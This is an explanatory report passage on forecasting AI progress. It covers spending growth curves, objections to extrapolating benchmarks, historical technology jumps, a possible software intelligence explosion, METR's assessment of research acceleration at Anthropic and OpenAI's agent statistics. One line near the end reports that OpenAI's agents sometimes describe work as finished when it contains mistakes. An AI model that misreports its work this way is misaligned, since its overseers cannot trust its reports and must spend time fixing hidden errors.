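With k = 0.5, spending at first grows at a rate of 50% a year in all three cases. The solutions are (1 + t/4)² for g = 0.5, e^(t/2) for g = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for g = 1.5, where t is the time in years:

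| | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending after 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| After 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| After 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| After 4 years | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |
| Time for the first doubling | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Time for the second doubling | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |

Nobody can spend an infinite amount, so growth with g above 1 has to slow down before the fourth year. The equation is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. Nobody has reliably measured g for AI, and it probably changes over time. But the table shows why a short record is so little help in predicting the future. After one year the highest figure is only 14% above the lowest, a gap that a few large deals could hide. Two years later the highest is more than five times the lowest.

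Three things mainly determine g. The first is the return to research. If each doubling of spending buys a smaller improvement than the last, g falls. The second is how much customers and investors will pay for an improvement, which can rise suddenly when a product becomes reliable enough to use. The third is supply. When factories cannot make more chips, extra money raises the price of chips instead of the number made, and g falls.

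Revenue figures make g easy to misread because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Taken alone, those totals would suggest g above 1. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and a total speeds up as its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. If one company with revenue of 10 keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and another with revenue of 1 keeps growing tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. This acceleration ends once the faster company dominates the total, unless that company speeds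 up too. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to 4.7-fold a year and well below its earlier pace, though one quarter is a very short record.

### Objections to extending benchmark trends

Critics distrust forecasts that continue a line through past scores for several reasons, most obviously because the lines are short. Epoch AI tested four measures and found that progress had sped up on three. On those three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best predicted later scores. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the scores about as well. The data therefore show that progress sped up around 2024, but not whether it is still speeding up.

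One reply is that different measures agree that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% speed-up in its Capabilities Index to April 2024 and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

A harder problem is that people chart the tests whose scores are moving and lose interest in the others. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who followed speech recognition until 2013 might have predicted its scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016. WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's test, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a situation that developers had not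 trained their models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

Developers can also train for the test. Witkin notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's original tasks, have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. *How to game the METR plot* adds that few of the tasks take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and that most of those are security puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy training examples of both kinds.

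But leaked answers cannot explain the whole trend. Kinniment and colleagues found continued fast growth on new and harder tasks, and nobody could have leaked proofs of open mathematical problems. Developers also aim at programming because customers pay for it, so some of the selection favours useful skills. The objection does still limit what the trend covers. Extrapolating programming scores gives a forecast only for programming and similar work, where a computer can check the answer.

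Ceilings on test scores create the opposite error, making steady progress look like a slowdown. Scores flatten near 100% even if a program's mistakes keep halving. Error rates and combined indexes avoid most of this problem, but they can't help when the tests don't exist yet. Second Thoughts observes that nobody had built benchmarks hard enough for the models of 2027, so there was no score to extrapolate.

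Benchmark curves may also look smooth because researchers stop tuning once they hold the record. Batch normalisation, a 2015 method that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, lowered the best top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Later networks would have done far worse without it, so the method was probably worth much more than 0.12 points. A team with a different goal might have kept tuning and produced a jump. But other teams can start with the new method and add their own ideas, so within a few years the curve includes most of the progress. Stopping early therefore changes the size of single steps more than the slope, which gives more reason to doubt that progress will stay smooth than that it will stay fast.

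Finally, spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, an industry spending 0.1% of the world's output would be spending all of it after five and a half years. The trend must end, probably well before that point. By one estimate, better methods account for about half of recent progress, so progress would continue after spending levelled off. But it could slow by more than half if researchers also had less computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

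### How often technologies jump

Other technologies give a rough idea of how common sudden change is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, as the group did for AlexNet.

The group looked for such jumps in 37 trends (38 by another count in the same study), from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns. Some of the results:

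| Event | Measure | Extra years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of delivering a military load | 351 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors on ImageNet | about 3 to 6 |

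*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, five more that clearly brought between ten and a hundred years, and another 48 jumps in trends too noisy or too short for a confident judgement. About 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump of over a century. That is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps. Averaged over all the years studied, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump a year, or 1% a decade. This average includes long stretches of early history with poor records, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

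Lasting changes of pace were more common. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. Grace calls the link a quick observation that someone should check. If the link holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue. That would have been good advice after AlexNet, and it would also apply to the sudden run of solved mathematical problems in 2026.

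Some jumps were predictable. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner but could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then became faster for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest transatlantic crossing. When one had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, but not someone who looked only at past transatlantic records.

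The study also includes an accelerating trend that did not continue. The largest ships of the British navy grew for more than two centuries along a curve like the one for g = 1.5, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern, a giant passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of this steeper curve. Builders could make such a ship before anyone had a profitable use for it. It ran at a loss and ended up laying telegraph cables, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for 40 years.

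### When AI does the research

The strongest argument that progress will speed up again depends on a second feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which works out under what conditions this loop would sustain itself if AI did all the research and nobody added computers.

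In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, who work towards the next doubling. Each doubling is harder than the last, and the outcome depends on how much harder:

| | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
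| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last. In the second row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the total time stays under eight months, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would interrupt this pattern before then.

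Forethought states the condition in terms of r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. The loop sustains itself if r is above 1. If R is the total research done, software quality is proportional to R^r. The number of AI researchers that a fixed set of computers can run is proportional to that quality, so research accumulates at the rate dR/dt = k × R^r. This is the investment equation with r in place of g.

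The evidence on r is thin. Epoch AI used growth in efficiency and in the number of human researchers to estimate r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem. Forethought's best guess was 1 to 4 after counting new abilities as well as efficiency, and 0.5 to 2 after allowing for a fixed supply of computers. The second range includes 1, so it doesn't settle whether the loop would sustain itself.

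Even a loop that slows down could bring a lot of progress. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took 30 days, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in less than a year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

No company has handed all of its research to AI, but Anthropic has handed over enough for outsiders to look for an effect on its pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an eleven-week investigation with access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

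The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

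METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the shares simply add up, then without that help Anthropic would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's doubts. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The second doubt is less convincing for the industry as a whole, because Epoch AI's index was already rising almost twice as fast in the comparison period as in the two years before it.

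Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of an earlier model a few months before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, its wording and earlier research in which people answered such questions badly.

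The largest weakness is that outsiders cannot check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions, so the claim of some acceleration is credible, but the exact factor of two is much less certain.

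It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that the doubling arrived several months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. However, that scenario had been too optimistic about the length of software tasks.

A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but then gave no further gains, progress would run at twice the old speed and stay there. In the equation, k would be larger and g would be the same. To tell the difference, METR would need to see the pace rise again as the models improve, which will take at least another year or so of data.

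### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures show a larger increase in its agents' activity than in results. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, to 46%. Over the year, their total working time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's figure for the whole industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two cover different models and periods.

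OpenAI had warned of this gap in September, saying that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The company also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Someone who would make the first trade thinks 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, which means agents make each person's work about 1.7 times as valuable. This is far below the factor of 12 from Anthropic's polls, and perhaps more believable, because people had to compare agents with something else they needed. But it is a survey of opinions at one company.

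### Scarce compute and work that is hard to check

An AI system doing research needs computing power to run experiments as well as to run itself. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and some of it may have depended on that growth, since each increase in scale gave researchers new and fairly easy improvements to find. If the supply of chips were fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

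Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Long training runs are another obstacle, but if methods become 30 times as efficient, a company can cut the length of its next run to a third and still train a system with ten times the effective compute. These are arguments about what researchers could do, and nobody has tested them with a fixed supply of chips. In its investigation at Anthropic, METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times and was not confident in the conclusion.

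The other obstacle is the part of research that AI does badly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August 2026 Claude could do most of the work from a short instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. Suppose this were also 26% of everyone's working time, AI did it instantly, and AI helped with nothing else. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the rest. But if people had to do even a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast.

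Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a team's output of code can rise several times more than its progress. When code becomes easier to produce, the team can test many more ideas and still find good ones about as rarely as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Some of the weak spots of OpenAI's agents are in research itself. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but in only 29% of attempts to build the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they struggle to plan experiments and that work they report as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research idea is worth a month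 of a data centre's time. OpenAI's staff said that the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models still came mostly from people. But one pretraining specialist credited an agent with important ideas. Another still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.
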